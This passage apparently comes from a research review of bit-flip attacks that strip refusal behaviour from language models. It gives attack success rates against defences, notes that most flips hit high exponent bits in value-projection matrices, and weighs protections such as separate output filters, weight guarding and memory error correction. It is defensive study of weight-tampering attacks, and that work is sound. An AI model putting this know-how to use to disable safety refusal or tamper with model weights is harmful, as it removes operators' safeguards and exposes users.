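| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 93.1% | 40.3% | 88.1% | 15.7% | 90.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.8% | 73.0% | 88.1% | 0% | 84.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 86.8% | 11.3% | 81.8% | 7.6% | 91.2% |
| Average | 88.9% | 41.5% | 86.0% | 7.8% | 88.7% |

Both defences failed almost completely against attackers who prepared for them. Intention Analysis relies on the damaged model to judge the request, so it has the same weak point as ordinary refusal. Its good result against an unprepared attacker mainly shows that the flips were tuned to a particular form of prompt. Operators could therefore gain some protection by keeping their prompts secret, but they would lose it if the prompts leaked.

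A separate filter has its own weights, so it does not have this problem. If it ran on a different machine, an attacker who shares the main model's GPU could not reach it and would need to find and exploit a second weakness at the same time. Coalson and colleagues describe defences that use separate models as effective but computationally heavy, because they can require several extra calculations for each token. A small classifier that reads only the finished answer would need less computation, but the user would have to wait for its result.

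Filters protect only services whose operators run them. Someone who downloads a tampered model and runs it at home usually has no filter. Safety classifiers can also misjudge distorted text, but this limitation is less serious here because the answers most worth blocking are fluent.

### Whether guarding the outliers would be enough

Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in any model, so a system could easily keep spare copies of them. This would be worthwhile as protection against collapse, but it would have blocked few, if any, of the flips that Coalson and colleagues used against refusal, because most of those changed very small weights.

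Protecting the ordinary weights that multiply outlier activations is more promising. The weights that multiply one coordinate out of 4,096 make up only 0.02% of a matrix, and all the collapses that Liu and Chen traced involved weights of this kind. Protecting them should prevent many such collapses with little overhead. It might also stop some attacks on refusal, but Coalson and colleagues did not report how many of their flips were in these weights.

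A protection designed to preserve fluency might neglect the parts of a model that matter most for refusal. In the *ReaLM* experiments, value-projection matrices tolerated errors fairly well, and in OPT-1.3B Xie and colleagues saved the most energy there by letting more errors through. Yet the bit flips that Coalson and colleagues used to remove refusal were disproportionately in these matrices. The two results don't conflict, because random calculation errors are different from chosen changes to weights. But they show that low perplexity is a poor guide to which parts of a model need protection for safety.

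Protecting particular bits would fit the evidence better than protecting particular weights, because the two highest exponent bits accounted for 95.5% of the flips in the main attack. But storing a spare copy of those two bits for every 16-bit weight would take 12.5% more memory. That is about twice the extra memory needed for ordinary error correction, which covers all 16 bits and can repair single errors as well as detect them.

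Partial protection makes more sense against accidents than against attackers. Guarding some weights doesn't make a random fault more likely to hit the others, so protecting the weights where a fault would do the most harm reduces the total risk. An attacker, however, can look for whatever remains exposed, as the results for weight clipping show. Refusal is therefore safer with protections that don't depend on knowing where the weak point is, such as error correction for the whole memory, a GPU not shared with untrusted users, and a separate filter on the model's answers.
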